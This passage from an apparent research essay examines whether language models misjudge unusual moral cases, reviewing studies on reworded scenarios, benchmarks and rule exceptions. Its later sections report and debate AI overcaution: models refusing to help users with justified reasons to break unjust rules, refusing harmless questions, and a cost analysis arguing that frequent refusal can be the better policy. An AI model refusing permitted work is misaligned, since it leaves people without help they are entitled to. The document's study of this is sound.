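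The reply is also incomplete, because a base model that has a rich concept of wrongdoing also has rich concepts of what most people readily condemn, what a rater is likely to notice, and what would embarrass a company. Feedback on typical cases fits all of these concepts. A richer set of concepts is more likely to include the right one, but it also includes more wrong ones that the model could learn instead.

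Armstrong points out that the model must also act on the right concept, not just have it. Teaching it to do so requires further training, which will also consist of examples from a limited range of situations.

### What evidence would decide between them?

Researchers could fine-tune several base models on typical pairs only, then test them on atypical cases where nearly everyone agrees about the answer. They would need to leave whole kinds of cases out of the training data, such as all cases of harm spread over many people, not just particular examples. Otherwise, the models might do well only because they had trained on similar cases.

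If the reply from pretraining is right, the models should do almost as well on these atypical cases as on typical ones, and models with better pretraining should do better still. Copies with different pretraining seeds should also give the same verdicts. If they disagree, neither the feedback nor the pretraining has settled which rule to follow. If they agree on the wrong verdict, something they share is causing the error, and comparing base models with finished assistants can help show whether it comes from feedback.

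Adding disputed pairs a few at a time would show how strong the starting preference is. A model that switches to rule B after about 13 pairs, as in the earlier calculation, began with a preference of roughly 7 nats for rule A. A model that follows rule B without any disputed pairs did not need them in its feedback data. Researchers should then weaken the drift penalty and test what the models do as well as what they say, because strong optimization against a flawed reward model may undo a good verdict.

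Such an experiment could settle much of the disagreement about cases like the dishonest invoices. Where people don't agree on an answer, researchers could still measure whether models extend their values consistently, or as people would after thinking about it, but they would first have to decide which counts as success.

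## Do models misjudge unusual moral cases?

The clearest test would give a finished model atypical cases on which nearly everyone agrees, so that any disagreement with the consensus counts as a mistake. The best-known experiments mostly use scenarios that researchers reworded, clear cases surrounded by irrelevant detail, or dilemmas that divide people. A model can fail these tests for reasons unrelated to typicality, or pass them without being given an atypical case.

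### Changing a word or two

In 2023, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with people on 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to harming someone badly. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

This leaves more room for serious mistakes than it may seem. Suppose a model gives exactly the average human rating except in a fraction f of scenarios, where it gives the same rating with the opposite sign. If the ratings average zero and the reversed scenarios are about as extreme as the rest, the correlation is

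r = (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f.

A correlation of 0.95 then allows f to be 2.5%, so the model could get about 12 of the 464 scenarios exactly backwards. The correlation would be just as high if all 12 were atypical.

GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the scenarios in training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that models extend their judgments to sentences with similar wording rather than similar meaning, which is a version of premise 3. To test this, they changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios so that the sentence looked much the same but meant something different. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

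In one original scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. People rated this −2.36 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.47. When the neighbour was changed to an elderly mosquito, people's average rating rose to 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only to −3.28. The table shows the results for all 30 scenarios. The last column gives the average size of the change in rating between the two versions of each scenario.

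| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments, did no better than the original Llama. The two models based on Llama reacted to the new meanings more than the other two did. All four models were small or old by 2025 standards.

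Dillion and Gray replied in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pointing out that some of the reworded sentences hardly describe a situation at all, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. In a new experiment, participants found the reworded sentences more confusing than the originals (an average confusion score of 2.70, against 1.45) and disagreed more about how to rate them.

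The researchers then reworded 72 scenarios to change how much an act helped or harmed someone, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the agent acted on purpose. The new versions still described situations that people could picture. Four models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, rated them. Their ratings correlated with those of 727 Americans at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 for the original versions. The models' average error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that chance could explain.

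This is a strong reply, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini had done badly on the earlier rewordings, but confusion explains only part of the models' extra error. On the scenarios from Schröder and colleagues, the models' average error was 1.08 points larger for the reworded versions than for the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each sentence reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and also adjusting for how much their ratings varied reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. With only 30 pairs of sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which just includes the original gap. Dillion and colleagues also acknowledge that people's ratings may vary because a scenario is hard to judge, not just because it is unclear. In that case, the second adjustment would hide some of the models' real mistakes.

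Some of the worst mistakes were about clear sentences. GPT-4o-mini rated taking a shortcut to win a marathon at −3.8 and running on the course to win at −3.9, while people rated them at −2.51 and 1.22. The model also gave 3.81 to a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, which people rated at −1.35. The instructions warned that surprising words were not mistakes, so the model had little reason to treat the new words as typing errors. People gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so many of them probably misread it as helping him across.

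The scenarios in both experiments are reworded rather than atypical by design. The marathon sentence, for example, resembles a description of cheating but describes an ordinary way to win a race. This superficial resemblance led GPT-4o-mini to rate it wrongly. Some of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios are probably atypical in the relevant sense, since they change parts of the moral dyad. But the comparison is between old and new scenarios, not typical and atypical ones, so the averages could hide a few bad mistakes about atypical cases.

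### Finding the facts that matter

A model that gives the same rating as people may still have overlooked an important fact. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the steps that lead to a verdict. It asked six models and a group of laypeople to list the morally relevant features of a short story, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each step.

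The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets. No model did significantly worse than laypeople at any step, and four of the six did better at identifying the relevant features. For the second experiment, the researchers took unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to choose 12 of them. Readers of these stories had to find the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Three of the models did worse than laypeople at identifying relevant features, and the other three did about as well as laypeople.

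The differences between models and laypeople were modest. Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so we can convert their scores into probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst on the new stories, scoring 0.35 below laypeople. At that score, a judge would prefer its list of features to a layperson's 41% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o did best on the published stories, where a judge would prefer its list 58% of the time.

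The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each story but used each model's first response. They did this in both experiments, though, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second. Professional philosophers did no better than laypeople on the new stories. Ordinary people may be as good as philosophers at analysing such cases, or the judges may have been unable to recognize a better moral analysis.

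It is also unclear why the second set of stories was harder. The stories were new to the models, had more irrelevant detail, and contained fewer morally loaded words. The shortage of such words matters most for atypical cases. The advertisement about the inspection in May, for example, contains no word like "lie" or "cheat" to alert a reader. If models rely on such words, they may do badly on cases like this even without distracting details.

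The same laboratory followed up with the 1,000-case test in which distractions changed how many features models listed but did not change their content much. Kilov and colleagues compared the content using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature a model listed for the clean version of a case to the most similar feature it listed for the noisy version, then averaged the similarities. They then repeated the comparison starting from the noisy version.

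The eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases had similarities between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The researchers also tested a model with only half a billion parameters, and its similarities fell to about 0.61 or below for several kinds of noise. The measure can therefore detect at least a severe failure.

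In his July 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar describes the results of this and other work by his lab. He writes that the models "see right through the noise" and that this part of moral competence seems basically solved for written cases, though he acknowledges that the test may not be sensitive enough.

There are two reasons to think that it isn't. First, it measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that gave the same generic list for every version of a case would get a perfect score. Second, averaging can hide a single vital omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the advertisement about the inspection in May, including the mechanic's warning. In the noisy version it leaves out the warning, so the closest match for that feature has a similarity of only 0.61, while the other nine still match at 0.86. The average is

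(9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10 = 0.835.

That is well within the range of the eight models' scores, although the model has missed the one fact that makes the advertisement dangerous.

The follow-up also didn't compare models with people, and its cases contained plenty of moral vocabulary, unlike the stories in the second experiment, which had lost much of theirs. It therefore doesn't show whether newer models have caught up with laypeople on stories that lack the usual moral words.

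### Weak reasoning or harsh marking?

MoReBench, a benchmark that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, also tests reasoning rather than verdicts. Philosophers wrote a grading rubric for each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, 500 of which are public. A model writes an analysis of a dilemma, and a second model checks whether the analysis meets each of the rubric's criteria, usually 10 to 30 in number. Strong models scored only about 60–75%.

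*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, a re-analysis by Lazar and Menghang Zhu, attributes the low scores partly to the rubrics. Many of the philosophers' criteria ask for more than one thing, such as that a proposal be both "suitable and humane". Others require an analysis to mention a consideration and explain how it affects the conclusion. The philosophers had been instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this instruction and proposed new wording for those that failed, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. After 44% of the criteria were changed, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

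This rise probably overstates the effect of bad wording, because more general criteria are also easier to meet. The re-analysis includes a more convincing comparison, which uses 5,181 pairs of criteria, one by a philosopher and one by a model, that make the same or a closely related point about the same dilemma. When Zhu and Lazar scored the same analyses against both, the analyses met 81.4% of the philosophers' criteria and 89.4% of the models'. This suggests wording explains a gap of about eight points.

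Small models' scores are another reason for caution. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, which can run on a laptop, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models analyse moral dilemmas almost as well as the best ones, or the rewritten benchmark doesn't separate good analyses from mediocre ones. The finding that models can write rubrics with most of the philosophers' considerations has a similar weakness. The rubrics written by Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, included 81% of those considerations, but its analyses scored only 54% against the original criteria.

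Even the original scores are hard to interpret because no philosopher has taken the same test. Lazar points out that without a human score for comparison, we don't know how good a score of 60% or 70% is. A philosopher's short analysis of a dilemma might also leave out many of the points in a colleague's rubric.

The dilemmas in MoReBench are mostly disputed or difficult rather than atypical, but the re-analysis gives a hint that models may be more likely than philosophers to overlook harm spread over many people, as when customers each lose a dollar. The models' rubrics contained more unique considerations overall, but the philosophers' contained more about effects on institutions, society or the public (198, against 135 for the models). This difference may not hold more generally, because Zhu and Lazar chose the 100 dilemmas in this comparison on the grounds that the philosophers' rubrics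 seemed to contain many points that the models' lacked.

### Foul smells and family members

Two experiments from 2026 instead changed the information around a dilemma. Both drew on MoralChoice, a dataset that Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. Each scenario describes a situation in a sentence and offers two actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. The other 680 are dilemmas in which both actions break a moral rule, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

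Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories before the scenarios. Some were unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell, and others were pleasant or neutral. The idea came from psychological experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of baking and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

In the clear scenarios, unpleasant stories reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by 30 percentage points on average. Most of this drop did not depend on the story being unpleasant, because the effects of unpleasant and neutral stories differed by nine points or less in every model. Neutral stories must therefore have reduced Llama's probability by at least 20 points. Emotion mattered more in a test of everyday moral judgments, where unpleasant stories made Gemma 3 4B 48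 points more likely to call an act wrong and neutral stories made it slightly less likely.

Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did letting Qwen3 4B reason before it answered. In one case, Qwen wrote that a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and treated this as relevant to the choice. It seems to have predicted what the user would do instead of working out what the user should do. If so, it misread the question and did not necessarily make a moral error.

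These are mostly noisy versions of typical or disputed cases. The effects were largest in models with three or four billion parameters, and GPT-4.1, the one large model in the main experiment, was less affected. Kilov and colleagues used the same stories as distractions when testing eight larger, newer models, and the models' lists of relevant features changed little. The two results are compatible because the models differ so much in size and because a model could list the same features each time but still choose a different action.

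The other experiment, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added information that arguably should affect the judgment. It started with disputed MoralChoice dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. New versions stated the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

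In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, the new versions also made people more likely to break the rule, by 8 to 12 points. But family ties had the largest effect on people and explicit consequences the smallest, while explicit consequences had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to the changes as people did. This supports the worry that good results on one version of a case don't guarantee human-like judgment on the next.

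The survey doesn't show that the models were wrong. Philosophers have long debated whether a person may break a rule for her own children but not for a stranger's, and a model that gives family ties less weight than most people do may have the better answer. The survey was also small. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 13 of the 20 original dilemmas (65%), one of the highest rates.

### Crashes that nobody can avoid

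The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as a pedestrian or a passenger, or a person or a pet. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) put thousands of these choices to each of 52 models from 2023 and 2024.

Researchers measured how much a characteristic changes someone's chance of being spared by a car. People's preference for humans over pets was about 0.6, which means that they spared the humans about 80% of the time and the pets about 20% of the time when they had to choose between them. GPT-4's preference was above 0.9. GPT-4 also preferred pedestrians to passengers much more strongly than people did (0.5, compared with 0.1). Many other models exaggerated human preferences in the same way.

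Part of this exaggeration comes from comparing one model with a whole population. If 80% of people would spare the human, someone who always agreed with the majority would have a value of 1.0, even though her opinions are not extreme. Feedback training could have a similar effect when the drift penalty is weak. With the penalty at β = 0.5, a model trained on an 80% preference would choose the favoured answer 94% of the time if the two answers started out equally likely, giving a value of 0.88. Training could therefore turn a human preference into a near-certainty, but this calculation doesn't show that it did so in GPT-4.

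Other results are harder to explain as exaggeration. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly preferred to spare passengers (−0.7), and a later version preferred pedestrians just as strongly (0.7), while people were close to indifferent. This may be underspecification, with small differences in training determining a preference that the data left open. Larger open models tended to be closer to people's preferences, but new versions of a model were sometimes further from them than old ones.

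These crashes are rare, and people disagree about many of the choices. They may not be atypical as harms, since the car kills identifiable victims, but no one acts maliciously and someone will die whatever the car does. Differences between a model's choices and the human average are not necessarily mistakes, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto do not treat them all as mistakes. They note that German guidelines for automated driving warn against a purely utilitarian approach, so a model that always saved the larger group could go against official advice even if most people agreed with the model.

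### What newer models still get wrong

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, and laboratories have released stronger ones since. The early mistakes about reworded sentences may therefore be weak evidence about current models. Lazar thinks the best models already reason about most written moral problems better than the typical person does. He also lists some remaining failures, including inconsistent preferences and refusals to help people get around unjust or absurd rules.

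Models may also be poor at recognizing their own mistakes. Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-5 how confident it was in each of its moral ratings. It was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, and very good at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (a correlation of 0.81). But its confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (a correlation of −0.02). Developers could use GPT-5 to find disputed or unclear cases, but its confidence would not help them find atypical cases that people judge easily but the model gets wrong.

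Models that do well on written cases may not do as well with what they see through a camera, because the writer of a few-hundred-word story has already left out most of what a witness would have seen. On EgoNormia, a benchmark of first-person video, models were far worse than people at judging how someone should behave. Lazar and his colleagues thought that many of its multiple-choice questions had no single right answer, so they labelled 190 clips themselves and asked models for a full moral analysis. They have no human scores to compare with the models', and Lazar says it is too early to conclude anything definite about how well models do this.

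The largest gap is between analysing a case and acting in one. Lazar says his laboratory has mainly studied whether models can recognize and understand moral reasons, an ability that does not guarantee they will act on those reasons. To find out whether a model would write the misleading advertisement while working as a sales agent, researchers would have to give it that job without telling it that the advertisement is a moral test.

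## Do models see when a rule should give way?

The truthful advertisement about the inspection in May is wrong even though it looks innocent. Models can also make the opposite mistake with justified exceptions, which look like ordinary violations even though the reason for the rule doesn't apply or something more important outweighs it. A driver who speeds to get a child with a severe allergic reaction to hospital breaks the same law as a driver who is late for work, but few people would condemn both. A model that judges by resemblance probably would, so justified exceptions are a good test of premise 3.

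### How people decide

Psychologists have used queues to study exceptions to rules, because almost everyone knows the rule against jumping them. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, presented 301 people with a range of reasons someone might have for going to the front of the line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For example, one customer needs to replace a spoon he dropped, and another wants to buy a second soda.

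Approval varied widely between scenarios, whereas people who simply applied the rule would have rejected nearly every reason. The answers also fitted poorly with a rule that lets people skip the queue only if they don't want what it is for. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly larger version of the study, in which 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, although she wants food like everyone else. Only 5% would let someone whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front.

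Participants in the first study also rated how each act would affect the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation did it. This last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts. But people who already disapproved of an act may have imagined worse consequences, just as people who condemn an act tend to see victims in it.

Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do something. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) proposed that ordinary people use it too. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested this without relying on people's own estimates of the consequences. Participants watched 39 clips of a video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue.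 The researchers calculated how this affected the others, then simulated what would have happened if all eight had headed straight for the water.

In one clip, a character sneaks ahead onto a narrow path to a well. This hardly delays anyone and even improves the group's total time, but participants judged it wrong. If everyone had rushed for the path, they would have blocked one another. Across all the clips, universalization combined with measures of welfare, harm and inequality predicted the average verdicts very well (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.84 without universalization). The improvement is modest because the other measures already explain most of the verdicts. No participant condemned every departure from the queue.

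*How universal is universalization?* notes that earlier studies of universalization used only English-speaking residents of the United States, so this evidence comes from a narrow group. Still, the experiments suggest that people consider a rule's purpose and the likely consequences of breaking it, as well as its wording. A rule-based account of moral learning would have to explain this.

### What models did in 2022

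Jin and colleagues turned such experiments into a test for language models, called MoralExceptQA. It has 148 short cases about three rules: not jumping a queue, not damaging a neighbour's property, and not "cannonballing" into a pool at a summer camp. They invented the pool rule so that models could not have learned its exceptions from earlier discussions, and gave it a purpose, such as protecting paintings beside the pool from splashes. They then varied the details. For instance, most people think a child may jump in if a bee is attacking her.

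The correct answer is whatever most participants said, and in 61% of cases they said the rule should stand. A program that always upheld the rule would therefore get 61% right. InstructGPT got 64% right, and in 98.5% of its mistakes it forbade something most participants allowed.

Jin and colleagues improved on this by asking InstructGPT several questions before the final one, including what the rule was for and who would gain or lose if someone broke it. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the mistakes became more balanced, with 67% of them too strict. Its weighted F1 score, which penalizes a model for always giving the same answer, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100. InstructGPT was especially bad at judging whether an act fitted the purpose of a rule, answering 40% of those questions correctly, compared with 37% for random guessing.

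If InstructGPT relied on wording, cases with similar text should get similar answers. The correlation between text similarity and answer similarity was 0.90 among cases about bathroom queues, but only 0.19 across the whole test and −0.87 among cases containing the word "hundred". Keywords may have influenced some answers, but they don't explain most of the mistakes. InstructGPT's explanations are more revealing, because in 79% of cases they quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. The model may have learned the rule without learning its purpose.

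### Requests to get around bad rules

Models have improved greatly since then, and a newer test examines what they do when a user wants help breaking a rule. For *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests. In 209 control cases, the rule is fair and the user has no good reason to break it. In the other 1,081, which can be called justified cases, at least one of these is true:

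- The authority has no right to make the rule, as when a military junta has seized power.
- The rule itself is unjust, absurd or obsolete.
- The authority applies a reasonable rule unfairly, for example by punishing only one of many people who break it.
- The rule is fair, but the user has a compelling reason to break it.

The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords and families. In one case, a landlord makes tenants use an app to report suspicious activity and tells one tenant to watch the Somali family in unit 3B. The tenant wants to make the app send "all clear" reports automatically.

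Automated checks removed cases in which a model would have had a separate reason to refuse, such as a request to forge a document, and cases in which a politically moderate person would not immediately see the injustice. Two human reviewers each approved 98% of a sample of 200 cases. The test is therefore unusually relevant to the worry about atypical cases, because it leaves out most requests on which reasonable people would disagree.

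Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer gave the user practical help in breaking the rule. Its judgments closely matched those of two human reviewers.

The models helped in 24.6% of justified cases and 4.2% of control cases. The paper calls the other 75.4% of answers to justified cases refusals, but some are long and sympathetic and suggest a lawyer or a formal complaint. Such an answer may be useful to the tenant even though it doesn't tell her how to automate the app.

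More than half of the justified cases would also require knowledge that is dangerous if misused, such as how to get into a database or disable an alarm. The table shows one model from each family, plus a smaller Grok model. The last two columns leave out cases that require dangerous knowledge.

| Model | Helped, control | Helped, justified | Helped, control (no dangerous knowledge) | Helped, justified (no dangerous knowledge) |
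|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 83.3% |
| Grok-4-fast | 5.3% | 41.1% | 8.6% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 38.8% | 4.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 1.4% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 3.8% | 32.3% | 7.1% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5 | 3.3% | 26.0% | 1.4% | 44.7% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 0.0% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

All of these models helped more often when the user had a good reason, so they do not treat every violation alike. Some refusals can be explained by requests that involved dangerous knowledge, but even when those are excluded, the 18 versions failed to help in 59.6% of justified cases. Averaged over all versions, the models helped least often (22.7%) when the rule was fair but the user had a compelling reason to break it. These cases are the most similar to those in the queue experiments.

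A model can be willing to help without being good at judging when it should. Grok-4 helped most often, but it also helped a third of the people who had no good reason. Grok-4-fast was much better at distinguishing people who had a good reason from those who didn't. Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.4's results. It helped in 9.7% of justified cases with reasoning on and 9.9% with it off.

### Do the models see the injustice?

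Lazar calls the refusals "an artifact of post-training techniques, not a limitation in model capability". He largely blames GPT's results on OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which he thinks makes them too deferential to authority. The main evidence is that, among answers that withheld help when breaking the rule was justified, 56.5% discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. If a model can recognize that a rule is unjust and still won't help, its refusal probably doesn't come from a lack of moral understanding.

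This percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. People who checked GPT-5.4's judgments found that it too often counted answers as examining the rule. Even an answer that did examine the rule could conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the user should obey it. Pattison and colleagues also tested only finished models, so they could not compare behaviour before and after post-training. The version they label "GPT-5.4-base" appears to be the ordinary model with reasoning switched off, not a model from before post-training.

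"Blind" is also a poor description of many of the refusals. In one case, a church youth counsellor asks how to delete a record revealing that a boy is gay, because church elders will otherwise tell his violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes that the counsellor wants to protect the boy but declines, partly because the missing record could hurt the boy's case if abuse came to light later. The refusal may be wrong, but it takes the boy's situation into account.

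The paper has a stricter category for refusals that neither examine the rule nor mention a separate harm. Its figures for the 18 versions average about 14% of answers to justified cases, ranging from 0.5% for Nemotron-3 Super to 33.7% for the smaller Nemotron-3 Nano. The true average is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 also marked too many answers as mentioning a separate harm. Even so, models seem to overlook the injustice much less often than they decline to help.

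### When the prompt settles the priorities

A model might withhold help because it hasn't been told which value takes priority. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, first without guidance and then with a ranked list of priorities. One list puts preventing harm to humans first, then animals, then robots. Another puts avoiding direct physical harm to a person above reducing total harm.

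For each combination of a dilemma and one of four lists, the researchers worked out which action fitted the list best. They called a combination uncorrectable if the model chose a different action both with and without the list. The share of uncorrectable combinations ranged from 14.0% for Mistral Small 24B to 27.4% for Command-R 7B. It was highest in medical dilemmas, at 31.0% on average.

Many of these failures involved direct harm. All ten models usually diverted a runaway tram so that it killed one person instead of five, but nine usually would not push someone in front of it to save five, even when the list put saving the most people first. Singh and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to avoid anything that looks like direct harm, and that this habit overrides the instructions.

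Too much reluctance to cause direct harm fits the tram results but not every mistake. Command-R 7B, told to put human safety first, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, arguing that the robots might rescue people later. Small models may be bad at applying a ranked list of priorities, and *CORDA* did not test any of the leading models.

It is also unclear whether every uncorrectable answer is a fault. Many people would refuse to push a stranger to his death whatever list of priorities they were given, and a developer may not want a user's instructions to change a model's refusal. Singh and colleagues say they are measuring whether models can follow a set of priorities, not recommending that users be able to override safety behaviour.

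### Harmless questions that sound harmful

Models also refuse requests that break no rule. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for wants to prevent theft, but his question uses much the same words as a thief's. Refusing him is needless, and the similar wording is an obvious explanation for the refusal.

Several benchmarks measure whether models see when a rule should give way. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are safe. Among the 32 models its developers compared, those that scored better on safety also tended to refuse more of the safe prompts (a rank correlation of 0.89). This suggests a trade-off, but it may be avoidable, because model developers who train harder for safety may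 also use cruder methods.

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether to refuse it. A model that refuses to answer the shopkeeper's question could therefore still represent the question as harmless.

These benchmarks are older than the models in *Blind Refusal*, so their results are weak evidence of how often current models refuse harmless questions. The 59.6% figure is recent, but it doesn't measure such refusals, because every user in that test wanted to break a rule. A model could answer every question in XSTest and still refuse to help the tenant.

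### When refusal is the better policy

A developer may have good reasons to prefer a model that refuses too often. Suppose that refusing someone with a good reason costs 1 unit, and helping someone without one costs c units. If p is the probability that a user has a good reason, helping is better when

p > c / (c + 1).

If wrongly helping and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the model should help whenever a good reason is more likely than not. If wrongly helping is ten times as bad, the model should help only when it is at least 91% sure there is a good reason.

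Results from *Blind Refusal* show how this affects the choice between models. Suppose 1,000 people with a good reason and 1,000 without one ask for help, and each model helps at the rates it showed across all cases.

| Model | Justified requests not helped | Unjustified requests helped | Total cost if c = 1 | Total cost if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 420 | 335 | 755 | 3,770 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 669 | 29 | 698 | 959 |
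| GPT-5.4 | 903 | 0 | 903 | 903 |

When wrongly giving help and wrongly refusing it count as equally bad, Claude Opus 4.6 does best of the three models. When wrongly giving help counts as ten times as bad, GPT-5.4 does best, even though it refuses 90% of the people who deserve help. The two models do equally well when wrongly giving help counts as about eight times as bad.

This break-even point is only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.6 helped in about six of the 209 control cases and GPT-5.4 in none, so a few different answers would change this estimate a lot. If GPT-5.4's true rate of helping in such cases were 1%, the break-even point would rise to about 12. The calculation also treats a sympathetic answer with useful legal advice as no better than a flat refusal.

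The mix of users matters even more. If only 200 of the 2,000 people had a good reason, GPT-5.4 would be the better choice if mistaken help did more than 0.9 times as much harm as mistaken refusal. Nobody knows the real mix, and it could change in response to the model's behaviour. A model usually can't check whether a father is violent or a landlord is racist. Suppose 90 honest people and 10 liars tell the same story. Helping all of them is worthwhile if mistaken help does less than nine times as much harm as mistaken refusal. If another 80 liars learn that the story works, helping is worthwhile only if mistaken help does less harm than mistaken refusal.

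A model is likely to treat everyone who sends the same message in much the same way, so its developer has to consider what would happen if all of them got help. People seem to ask a similar question about queues. A predictable rule is also harder to exploit than case-by-case judgment, and users can learn what to expect from it.

But the calculation leaves out some harms of widespread refusal. Pattison and colleagues point out that people have long used public forums to share advice about getting around bad rules. If people ask models instead, and the models refuse, this advice may become harder to find.

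The defence is also much stronger for some requests than for others. Instructions for breaking into a school database could do serious harm in the wrong hands, so c is high. Helping a tenant send "all clear" reports to her landlord's app would rarely do much harm, even if her story were false. A developer could therefore require the model to refuse dangerous requests predictably and let it use its judgment elsewhere. Some developers now train models on the reasons for rules, partly hoping to make that judgment reliable.

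A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has misjudged a case or is following a cautious policy. Researchers could check by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the tenant would be right to send the false reports. If the model answers yes but still won't help her, it has correctly judged the case to be an exception, and changing its behaviour would not require teaching it ethics.

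## Is feedback training to blame?

Several things could lead an assistant to find nothing wrong with the truthful advertisement about the inspection in May. It may have picked up the view from the many real advertisements in its base model's training data. The model may be too weak to connect the mechanic's warning with a crash. It may have been prompted to act as a salesman. Or raters may have rewarded lively sales copy without seeing a case where the copy put someone in danger. A single bad answer is consistent with all of these explanations, so researchers have to change one factor at a time to tell them apart.

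### Comparisons that separate the causes

| What researchers change | What they keep the same | What a difference in verdicts suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, or the time to reason | The trained model | The prompt or a lack of deliberation matters |
| Base model or finished assistant | Pretraining | Something in post-training matters |
| Preference training or imitation | The base model and, ideally, the data | The training method matters |
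| The base model | Post-training data and method | Pretraining matters |
| The random seed | Everything else | Chance matters |

The second comparison, between a base model and an assistant, is the most obvious one, but it has two weaknesses. Post-training has many stages, so a difference between the two models doesn't show that preference data caused it. A base model may also do badly because it continues the text instead of answering the question. One remedy is to first teach the base model to follow instructions using examples unrelated to values, then add preference training and measure only what changes in that last step.

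Feedback training could widen the gap between typical and atypical cases with or without making the model worse on atypical ones. Suppose a base model judges 90% of typical cases and 70% of atypical ones correctly. If feedback training raises these figures to 98% and 72%, the gap widens from 20 points to 26, but the model has improved on both. If the figures become 98% and 60%, the gap widens to 38 points, and feedback training has caused new mistakes on atypical cases. No published study seems to report accuracy before and after feedback training for both typical and atypical moral cases, so the available evidence is about related questions.

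### Training one value at a time

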